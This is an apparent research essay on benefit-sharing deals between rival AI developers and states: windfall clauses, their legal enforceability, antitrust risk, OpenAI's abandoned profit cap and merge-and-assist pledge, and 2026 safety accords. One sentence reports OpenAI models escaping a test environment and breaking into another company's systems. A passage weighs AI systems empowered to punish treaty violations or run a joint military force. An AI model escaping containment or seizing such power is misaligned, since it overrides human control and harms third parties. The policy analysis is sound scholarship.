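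Denderski and Stoltenberg also compared 70 countries. Those with poor public data shared about as much risk as those with good data, and both groups shared more than the countries in between. When they fitted their model to the figures, the pattern came mainly from differences in how secretive countries were, and better public data helped every group, including those with poor data. Having countries disclose what they privately knew improved risk sharing ten times as much as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund.

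These results come from a fitted model, not from observations of countries before and after they disclosed more. The gains are also modest. The 2015 version estimated that better public data in developing countries would permanently raise consumption by up to 0.83% there and up to 0.26% in industrial countries.

### The same conditions among AI developers

AI developers would have accurate private information if each knew much more about its own unreleased systems than its rivals did. Enforcement constraints would matter if a leader could leave a sharing agreement and lose little except the agreement's future benefits. The public signal could be an independent tester's published results for every developer's best internal system.

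Both conditions seem realistic, but the model also requires an agreement that already shares some of the gains and a lead that changes hands, so that today's leader expects to need help later. That might be true of developers that regularly overtake one another, but it would not be true of a developer that is gaining a permanent lead.

Publishing test results could therefore make an agreement more stable among developers that had already agreed to share. The comparison between disclosure and forecasting suggests that publishing the developers' own results would help more than better outside forecasts of who is ahead, although the tenfold difference comes from national income data and may not hold for AI developers. Disclosure before any agreement could still stop the leader from signing.

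### Whether a court could make the winner pay

In principle, a court can enforce a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would prevent some evasion through loopholes and accounting tricks. They concede that the clause alone probably can't deal with a firm that deliberately ignores its legal commitments.

A firm with a windfall could also spend heavily on looking for loopholes. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2020 critique that Cullen O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion spending up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. If the clause's drafters had $10 million, the firm could outspend them a million to one. For comparison, he cited a British libel case in which McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars against two campaigners who spent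 about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one.

Leike's $10 trillion is too high, because no firm would pay lawyers more than it owed. If gross world product were $268 trillion, an $11 trillion profit would create a debt of about $1.7 trillion at the clause's illustrative rates. That is still far more than anyone will spend on drafting. But each extra dollar spent on lawyers presumably achieves less than the last, and governments that stood to receive the money could hire lawyers too. O'Keefe would give the claim to a small number of recipients, make the firm pay their legal costs and turn the claim into a financial security.

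The recipients could win in court and still get too little. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, which John Bridge wrote as a law student, explains that English courts can award damages for a lost chance of future payments, but not if they consider the chance "remote speculation". A judge might think it absurd that one company will soon earn more than 1% of the world's output, even when the company knows that it will. The judge would have no such doubt once the profits were in the company's accounts. A company that plans to escape its commitment would therefore do best to act just before its windfall, while it knows more than the court.

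A court can also order a firm to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English courts won't do this if the recipient gave nothing in return, if they consider damages adequate, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party. Bridge describes a shareholder who privately believes one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the clause. The shareholder could push the firm to sell the unit to a company without a clause, in exchange for shares that go straight to the firm's own shareholders. To undo the sale, the recipients would have to prove what the unit was worth and that both companies had acted in bad faith.

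Any realistic chance of escaping payment weakens the participation constraint. Suppose the firm that owes $488 billion in 2060 thinks it has a 40% chance of breaching without having to pay. The expected judgment is then about $293 billion, so the firm will pay voluntarily only if legal costs, lost goodwill and other consequences would add at least $195 billion. The contract can't set a much larger sum for a breach, because English courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest.

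Bridge suggests letting experts estimate the damages, having the recipient provide something in return, and basing the clause on a special class of shares. English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and so are more willing to order a firm to hand them over. He doubts these changes would stop a determined firm with good lawyers, and he recommends getting a barrister's opinion on the whole analysis.

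Delaware law may be more helpful. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) reports that the state now permits penalty clauses in merger agreements and that its courts tend to respect terms calling for specific performance. A windfall clause is not a merger agreement, but the change shows that a legislature can relax the rule against penalties.

A Delaware court has also protected an uncertain future payment that a buyer tried to avoid. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, by the law firm Sidley, describes how Krafton bought a video game studio and agreed to an earnout, an extra payment that depends on later results. Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT to help plan how to avoid the earnout, and Krafton dismissed the studio's head. The court reinstated him and extended the earnout period by the time he had lost. Krafton was an ordinary company that could not defy the court,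 but a government might hesitate to enforce a judgment against a firm on which its economy or army depended.

The law is even less favourable to individuals who want to trade future wealth. Moorhouse points out that most common-law countries generally don't let people assign income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If a government later gave every citizen a share of a vast new resource, a court would probably not recognise an earlier deal to trade part of that share. The parties also can't put the wealth in escrow, where a third party holds it until the outcome is known, because they don't have it yet. Escrow could work if the government auctioned the resource instead, since people could stake money they already owned and the winner could use it to bid.

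### Competition law

Companies that share gains with their rivals may also break competition law. The European Union can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for an agreement that restricts competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), who studied the EU's rules in *AI & Antitrust*, see little danger in a windfall clause that a firm signs on its own with a trust. The danger increases if rivals promise one another to sign, because each might then limit its output to stay below the profit threshold. They still rate the risk as low, since a regulator would struggle to prove that firms would behave this way. The clause in Bova's model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it would probably require such a promise.

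A merge-and-assist pledge is riskier because it is a promise to stop competing. Two companies could break the law just by agreeing to adopt such pledges, even if neither ever had to act on them. This prohibition does not apply to a company that makes and carries out the pledge entirely on its own. Hua and Belfield advise developers not to persuade their rivals to make similar pledges. They also recommend cooperating early, since the legal risk is greater when the competitor being lost is close to building advanced AI itself.

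A direct agreement to split the prize, as in the two-firm example, would probably be riskier under competition law than either arrangement, because it would leave neither firm much reason to compete. The law may therefore most restrict the kind of agreement that early news is most likely to prevent.

American companies have little official guidance on how far they may cooperate with competitors. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that regulators withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in February 2026. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's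 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration suspects them of trying to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. An agreement to share profits would be harder to defend as a safety measure, unless the companies could show that it made the race less dangerous.

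### Four ways to bind a state

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China. Concern for their reputations or fear of sanctions might normally lead them to keep a promise, but neither would matter much to a state that could take nearly everything by cheating. Moorhouse considers four devices that might serve in place of a court.

Both states could expand in step, each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This would replace a single contest with a repeated one, in which each state has future cooperation to lose. It works only if each state can see what the other is building, both care enough about the future, and no single act of cheating can be decisive. Moorhouse compares this to nuclear arms control, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. A state that prepared in secret could still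 break away.

This device prevents either state from winning outright, so it leaves much less for mutual insurance to cover. It also depends on the two states continually getting good information about each other. News that could have stopped them from signing would help them keep the agreement afterwards.

Governments could negotiate in stages, with a first agreement that covers only the next 20 years or so and commits them to negotiate again near the end. Uncertain governments might sign this more readily than a permanent division of the future. Moorhouse gives the example of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years. States have also renegotiated other treaties as their circumstances changed.

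But the states will negotiate a second agreement knowing any news that arrived during the first. If they sign the first at even odds and one is a 90% favourite when it expires, equal division of the surplus in the logarithmic model will give the favourite 70% of what remains. The Hirshleifer effect therefore returns at each expiry date. Moorhouse adds that both states might race for a better bargaining position as expiry approaches, which could destroy even the first agreement.

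States could use AI systems to commit themselves to an agreement. Each could give a system the authority to punish cheating by the other, even when punishment no longer served any purpose. A state could also install a system that would damage the state's own assets if the state broke the agreement. In the two-firm example, the equivalent is a firm arranging in advance to lose more than 50 if it doesn't pay.

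Neither state could easily check that the other's system would do this, since a state could build one that passed inspection and then did nothing. Leaders might also refuse to hand such power to an untested system. Waiting for better technology would make the system more credible, but the same progress could reveal which state would win.

The two states could jointly build an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. The problem with past proposals for a world police force was that any force strong enough to do the job would be worth capturing. Moorhouse thinks jointly designed AI systems might be easier to inspect and harder to corrupt. But a force that could stop a state with a decisive strategic advantage would need such an advantage itself, and a hidden flaw in its design could hand that advantage to one side.

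In a less dramatic version, the two states would gradually merge functions they now perform separately, as European countries did with trade policy and competition regulation. Each would come to depend on the other before the race was over, so either would lose more by leaving. But rivals able to merge so deeply might not need much outside enforcement, and getting that far could take longer than the race.

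Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of these devices would work, but he is more hopeful than not. Balanced growth seems the most practical if neither state can suddenly break away, since it builds on existing methods of arms control. The enforcer and the self-commitment systems are designed for cases where a state can break away, but they require the most trust in untested technology.

### Signing an agreement that may fail

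A reader of finm's summary objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals. AI developers have also changed pledges before gaining anything like a decisive advantage. The partial answer in Moorhouse's paper is that an attractive agreement can be worth signing despite some risk of failure, especially if the parties can recover what they staked.

The two-firm example shows how much risk a firm could accept. Suppose one firm will certainly pay 50 if it wins, but its rival might not. If the rival never pays, the honest firm's expected utility is about 3.54, compared with 5 without an agreement. If the rival will pay with probability q, signing is worthwhile when

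½ × √50 + ½ × q × √50 ≥ 5, or equivalently **q ≥ 0.41**

The honest firm can sign even if it thinks its rival is somewhat more likely to cheat than to pay. In Moorhouse's logarithmic model, where losing is much worse, an honest state needs only about an 8% chance that its rival will honor an even split.

These figures assume that signing doesn't affect the race. If an honest state slowed down after signing and its chance of winning fell from 50% to 30%, it would need about a 34% chance that its rival would pay. With square-root utility, the required probability would rise from 41% to 58%. A state that doubts its rival can protect itself by continuing to race at full speed, but then the agreement does little to make the race safer.

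## The case for waiting until more is known

Rivals who sign a benefit-sharing agreement before they know who will lead also don't yet know how dangerous the race is, how much there will be to share, or what they will want to do with their share. The agreement they sign could therefore be a bad one even if everyone keeps it. If they wait, they lose some insurance but may choose better terms.

While neither side is far ahead, the rivals lose relatively little insurance by waiting, because most of it disappears only once one side is close to certain of winning. They are right to wait if the delay lets them improve the agreement by more than they lose. But they can't choose how much they will learn, and a single piece of news could make one side almost certain to win.

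### Information that helps people protect themselves

A household can prepare for a flood by buying an insurance policy or by moving its furniture upstairs. Economists call moving the furniture self-insurance, because it makes the loss smaller. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025), a mathematical paper on prevention, cites a classic finding that self-insurance is a substitute for a policy, so people do more to limit their own losses when policies cost more.

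A warning makes self-insurance easier but mutual insurance harder. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, model both effects in an economy where people have no insurance contracts but can pass on some of their risk through trade. Public information about coming shocks reduces people's risk by helping them react, but once everyone knows about a shock, the risk is harder to trade away. The information is worth having if people can protect themselves better than markets can, but if markets do better, it leaves society worse off, even if it is free and precise.

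In the example of the two farmers, suppose the dry field yields 100, and a farmer who knows her field will flood can harvest part of the crop early. If they split the harvest evenly and have no forecast, each is sure of 50. If they have a forecast but no agreement, one has 100 and the other has only what she saved. If both have square-root utility, they are better off with the forecast only if she can save more than about 17. With logarithmic utility, she must save more than 25, because the lost insurance matters more to them.

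An AI developer that learned early that it would lose the race could stop spending on it, switch to a specialised product, or sell itself while buyers were still interested. If it could recover value equal to a quarter of the prize this way, early news might be worth as much to the rivals as an agreement. A state whose rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could probably recover much less, so this argument for waiting is stronger for companies than for states.

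Gaballo and Ordoñez also found that people without information still get too little market insurance, because individuals ignore the benefits their trades bring to everyone else. Rivals who don't know which of them will lead may likewise fail to make an agreement, even though nothing prevents one.

### Regretting a deal

Moorhouse worries less about parties that make a sensible bet and lose than about those that later realise they reasoned poorly, whatever the outcome. The law already stops children from marrying, taking on debt or signing long employment contracts, because they may not appreciate what they are giving up.

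In one of his examples, the uncertainty is about how much wealth there will be, not who gets it. Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal chances. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if they turn out rich, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if they turn out poor. The deal raises Bob's certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5 and Annie's from 55 to 66.

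Suppose that, before the outcome is clear, Bob decides to use his wealth to help strangers and thinks each extra unit would do as much good as the last. By that standard, his prospects were worth 55 before the deal and are worth 44 after it.

A change in moral views can cause a far larger loss than this. Moorhouse imagines a 10% chance that a particular moral theory is correct, in which case each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. Ava cares about doing this good, but Ben doesn't. Each will have 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. They agree that Ben will give Ava all his units if it is correct, and that Ava will give Ben 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. But if Ben later comes to share Ava's concern, he will value his original prospects at 545 and his new ones at about 50.

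Moorhouse notes that governments may also be unsure how their values and ways of making decisions will develop, especially if officials don't fully trust or understand the AI advice they receive. Renegotiating in stages would help with this, but it would bring back the Hirshleifer effect at each stage.

Early signatories may also choose the wrong partners. An agreement among the leading AI developers of 2014 would have left out OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021.

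Uncertainty can even make people too keen on insurance. In two large surveys and a laboratory experiment, Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020) found that consumers would pay more for insurance when they were unsure of the underlying risk than when they knew it. This extra amount tended to be larger among less risk-averse people, who need insurance less. Consumers buying policies differ greatly from governments negotiating a treaty, but uncertainty about the odds might similarly draw parties into an early deal from which they would gain little.

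Moorhouse cites Russia as a warning. In the 1990s, its government gave all citizens vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up extremely wealthy.

The buyers understood the vouchers much better than the sellers did, so we can learn little from the episode about a treaty between two equally well-informed powers. It is a better guide to what might happen if ordinary citizens or small countries could sell their claims on the gains from AI. Moorhouse adds that bad early sales would be especially hard to recover from if people could no longer earn wealth back by working.

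### Tests, grounds for voiding and caps

Moorhouse would restrict early deals instead of banning them. For example, people would have to pass a test before signing to show that they understood the stakes. Ideally the test would also screen for good judgement, but he expects people to disagree about how strict it should be, as they already do about consent to organ donation, euthanasia and some elective surgery.

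An impartial body could also void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it, given what that party could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse thinks broader grounds may become feasible, because society could develop better protections and apply them retroactively, and AI could help judges weigh the claims. The parties could also agree to void their deal if a chosen future AI model judged it ill-conceived. People about to sign a disastrous deal may not think to include such a term, so a government could make it compulsory.

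A winner who has to pay would have a strong incentive to claim that the deal was a mistake. In the two-firm example, if the winner has a 25% chance of getting an even split voided, the agreement is worth as much to each firm as a guaranteed 43, instead of 50. Requiring the arbiter to decide before anyone knows who will win would avoid this, because neither firm would yet know whether it wanted the deal voided.

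A cap on commitments avoids the need to tell mistakes from bad luck. Moorhouse suggests letting each person commit at most about 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar cap on deals between rivals would preserve more than half of the benefit of an even split, because a small payment is worth a lot to a loser who has nothing else. In the logarithmic example with 10,000 units, if the winner promises to hand over 10%, each side's certainty equivalent rises from 100 to 3,000, compared with 5,000 under an even split.

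Rivals who are unsure whether to wait could therefore commit a small share now and decide about the rest when they know more.

### Who would control a windfall

A windfall clause reduces what a firm's owners keep, but critics object that it could increase the power of the executive who directs the donations. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company is entitled to 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits and she decides where the money goes, she gets 5% for herself and controls another 50%. The clause makes winning more attractive to her if she values directing a dollar of donations at more than 10 cents of her own money.

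The break-even value always equals the executive's ownership stake, whatever share of profits the clause takes. The problem is therefore worse when executives own little of the company they run.

Bova's model assumes that a firm values a donation equally whoever makes it. If executives instead valued only the donations they controlled, a windfall clause could make the race more intense. The clause could also make losing worse for a rival executive who owned shares in the winning company, since those shares would pay less.

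The version O'Keefe and colleagues designed sends the money to a separate distributor. That answers the criticism only if the firm's executives can't choose or pressure the people who run the distributor. A firm could remove all discretion by naming the final recipients in the contract, but it would then be choosing them before anyone knew who would most need help.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect too late. A company would pay large sums only once it was extraordinarily powerful, when it might be able to overturn or ignore the commitment. They calculate that a company whose profits equalled 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but the clause's illustrative rates actually imply 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the profits. The company would still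 keep more than four-fifths of its profits, so most of their objection stands.

Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company grow so large. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, before the government broke it up, and the British Crown nationalised the East India Company. These examples weaken their worry about enforcement, because a government that can nationalise a company can presumably make it pay its debts.

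As an alternative, Huang and Manning propose predistribution, which means spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI before the gains arrive. For example, governments could encourage AI companies to list on public stock markets, pool computing power internationally, and extend internet access to people who lack it. Huang and Manning concede that some of these measures could slow growth for a time. They also argue against waiting because, if AI replaces much of the workforce, wealthy owners will depend less on workers and may be less willing to compromise with them.

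Owning shares also suits people who don't yet know what they will want, because they can decide later how to spend the proceeds. But Russia also tried to spread ownership in advance, using vouchers, so a similar scheme for AI would probably have to limit how soon people could sell.

### Signing first and publishing afterwards

Much of the case for waiting disappears if the parties can fix their shares now and get the information later. In the table, the two farmers from earlier both have square-root utility, and the one facing the flood can save 20 units if she is warned.

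| Order of events | Farmer who stays dry | Farmer who is flooded | Certainty equivalent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement and no forecast | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Even split, no forecast | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Forecast, no agreement | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Even split, then forecast | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With 20 units at stake, the farmers would rather have the forecast than the agreement, but they do best if they sign first and hear the forecast afterwards.

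That result assumes that the flooded farmer still saves her crop. If the work is as burdensome to her as losing 12 units, she will do it when she can keep all 20. Under an even split she keeps only 10, so she won't save the crop unless the agreement also compensates her for the work. A trailing developer with a guaranteed share of the prize might similarly put less effort into finding another use for its staff and computers.

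Rivals can deal with many unknowns by making the terms depend on the outcome. The windfall clause's rates rise with profits, so nobody has to predict them. A pledge could also rise if the race turned out to be close. Moorhouse extends the idea to moral questions. Two people could agree on the wording of a question, a date, and a future AI model that would answer it, provided the model first passed agreed tests of fairness and rigour. The model's answer would determine who paid whom, or cancel the deal.

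No contract can provide for an outcome nobody has imagined, so there is still some reason to wait. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources without settling how the owners should use them, which would leave many of the hardest decisions until people are better informed.

Once parties share risk, disclosure by some can also benefit the rest. Denderski and Stoltenberg found that when one group of countries published better data, risk sharing could improve in other countries too.

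### Whether the effect justifies secrecy

The Hirshleifer effect is a reason for rivals to sign a benefit-sharing agreement before they publish. If they can sign first, they gain nothing from secrecy. They also gain nothing if they are never going to sign, because there is no insurance to protect. Withholding news helps only when an agreement is realistic but the news would otherwise come out before they could finish it, and they need to withhold it only until they sign.

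The case for secrecy also requires that the insurance it protects be worth more than the decisions that publication would improve. Suppose tests would reveal both who will win a two-firm race and a hidden flaw that could destroy the prize. The firms can agree to split the prize evenly without running the tests, or they can publish the results and fix the flaw but lose the chance of a deal. They are better off publishing if the flaw has more than about a 29% chance of causing disaster. If the results would only give one firm an 80% chance of winning, the firms could still make a deal afterwards, and publishing would be better for them at any risk above about 5%. The public would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the firms' insurance, so it would want publication at much lower risk.

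A developer that hides its results still knows them. If firm A's private tests show that it is certain to win, it will refuse to share the prize whether or not firm B has seen the results. To preserve the insurance, firm A would have to avoid finding out, by postponing the comparison with its rival as well as the announcement. It could do this only if its lead would stay hidden until someone ran a test.

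Tests for danger need not wait for an agreement. A developer can check whether its system would help someone make a biological weapon without comparing it to a rival's, and can publish the result immediately. Direct comparisons between laboratories reveal more about who will win and may do less to prevent accidents, so it makes more sense to delay those briefly. The two kinds of test overlap, because evidence that a system is unusually dangerous is often also evidence that it is unusually capable.

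## What AI developers' record shows

Whether rivals can still insure one another depends on how much they already know about who will win. As of December 2026, there is plenty of public evidence about which companies have the best models, but much less about which company or country will get most of the gains. While that evidence accumulated, OpenAI loosened its promises to share its gains, which were the best-known promises of this kind by any developer.

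### Who is ahead

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scores AI models on its Intelligence Index. In late October 2026 it announced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as "the new #1". In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65 and an OpenAI model second, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. First place therefore seems to have changed within weeks.

Which developer leads also depends on the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly tied on its benchmark index. But when Epoch graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Anthropic's model scored 17 points higher.

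Rankings of public models leave out unreleased systems, but rivals sometimes learn about those systems by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's computers. OpenAI later designated a forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical cyber capabilities. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, treats both events as failures of oversight. Both events also gave competitors evidence of how capable OpenAI's unreleased systems were.

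### Who is likely to win

Being ahead makes a company less willing to share only if it expects the lead to last. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a competitor can match today's best model that quickly, being first this month is weak evidence of who will win.

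A short lead would be worth much more if the leading model could speed up work on its successor, because the lead might then grow. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model had written most of the company's new code, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so this claim deserves more weight than one in a promotional post. But code is only one part of research. Anthropic separately estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

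Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its chief nevertheless said in late November that AI's help in building new AI was a major factor in recent gains. Each company chooses what to measure and when to publish it, so these figures can't show whose research is speeding up fastest.

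Forecasters disagree about how soon this will matter. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The Decoder quotes a post in which OpenAI says it expects AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research, alongside its own researchers, by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts in spring 2026 about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it comes this century.

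These forecasts cover when advanced AI will arrive but not who will build it. Even so, an early date alone makes a windfall clause more expensive to sign.

Rivals can probably learn more about the long run from computing capacity than from a ranking, because a country that lacks chips can't catch up in a few weeks. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate doesn't compare the two countries' total capacity. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability, though he thought computing power might still be the most important resource for research.

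Public evidence is more useful for predicting whether the United States or China will lead than for predicting which American company will. Chinese models are close behind, but the American advantage in chips gives the US government a reason to expect its lead to last. Among American companies, the one with the largest data centre does not have the best-ranked model, and a different model may rank first next month.

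None of these sources estimates the odds that a particular company or country will win. The evidence suggests that the companies are behind a partial, probably fairly thick, veil of ignorance. The veil seems thinner for the two governments, and their intelligence agencies may have information that makes it thinner still.

### From a profit cap to ordinary shares

OpenAI adopted its profit cap in March 2019, when its for-profit arm had around 100 employees. Investors and employees could earn only a limited return, negotiated with each in advance, and anything above it would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds as it made further progress.

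OpenAI also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees, so nearly all the gains would go to the nonprofit. All investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

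This was close to what O'Keefe and colleagues would recommend a year later, since the owners made the promise while it cost them little.

Some of the terms stayed private. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI removed the caps then in force without having disclosed their details.

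Under the 2019 plan, later investors would have kept less, so the public's terms would have improved as OpenAI's prospects did. Instead, the terms worsened as its prospects improved. OpenAI proposed a new structure in December 2024, made clear the following May that it would remove the caps, and completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same kind of stock, which rises in value with the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

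The Foundation previously held about 2% of the equity, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Whether the exchange was good for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take at most $1 trillion between them, a figure used only for illustration because the real total is not public. The table ignores the Foundation's old 2% stake and its right to extra shares under the new structure.

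| Total gains shared out | To the nonprofit under the caps | To the nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

A profit cap works like a windfall clause with a top rate of 100%, and OpenAI replaced its caps with a flat 26% stake for the nonprofit. The nonprofit does better with this stake until total gains reach about 1.35 times what the caps allowed investors, and worse after that. The public now has a larger claim on a moderately successful OpenAI, but a much smaller one on an OpenAI that wins the race and takes most of the gains.

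A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, reduces that loss. The Foundation will get additional stock if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years (about 17% a year), and the further the price has risen, the more it will get. Since OpenAI has not published all the terms, outsiders can't calculate how much of the old windfall the warrant would restore.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. In Bova's model, sharing makes a race safer because a losing firm benefits from the winner's donations, but the Foundation's shares and warrant pay only if OpenAI itself does well.

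The new arrangement has one advantage over the cap, because shares that the Foundation already owns are harder to take away than a promised future payment. Huang and Manning complained that a windfall clause pays only once a company is powerful enough to ignore it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote as chair of OpenAI's board that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources before AGI arrived, and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI risks.

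### What is left of the promise to assist a rival

The restructuring could also have ended OpenAI's merge-and-assist pledge, which the December 2024 proposal did not mention. The pledge survived because two state officials insisted on keeping the Charter. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it would follow. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the company's use of those principles among the conditions for not objecting to the deal.

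A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions the state had obtained. But OpenAI left the pledge out of the new company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that left out the pledge. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman comes closest to the old promise when he writes that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That wording would not require OpenAI to stop competing or help a rival finish first.

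Altman is similarly vague about sharing money. He writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part in creating value, whereas in 2019 OpenAI promised a specific part of its own profits. He acknowledges that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world and promises to be open about when and why its principles change. He does not explain why the pledge is missing.

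OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, with the pledge intact, so Euronews overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI had abandoned the pledge. But the Charter's presence there is weak evidence of what the company intends to do, because OpenAI had agreed with California to publish it, and neither side can end that agreement without the other's written consent.

In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the pledge and to describe its preparations for carrying it out. The campaign wanted the answer in the first annual mission report that the restructuring agreements require from OpenAI. It did not argue that OpenAI should step aside for a particular rival.

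It would be difficult to say when OpenAI should stop competing with another developer and start assisting it, as its Charter commits it to do. The Charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If the most aggressive forecasts are right, several developers, possibly including OpenAI, could reach that point at about the same time.

### Windfall clauses and the agreements of 2026

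No leading AI developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause in the six years since O'Keefe and colleagues published their design. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest equivalent. The company still describes broad benefit as its aim, and wrote in a 2026 post about distributing the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but that aim includes no amount or recipient, so it gives nobody a claim to a share.

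In September 2026, six rival AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

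These promises cover how each company manages its own risks and don't include a division of the gains, which may be partly why companies with different rankings could sign the same document. Reuters lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. An audit costs a leader about as much as it costs a follower, so neither has a special reason to refuse once it knows who is ahead.

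On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went further on safety, but again not on money. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also defend commercial competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent power from concentrating.

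A shared limit on capabilities could still help rivals reach a benefit-sharing agreement later. If every laboratory had to stop at the same level until safeguards were ready, it would be harder for one to pull far ahead, and rivals would remain partly unsure who would win for longer. The limit would have to cover systems that companies use internally as well as those they sell, or a laboratory could gain a decisive lead in private.

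### Did better prospects weaken the pledges?

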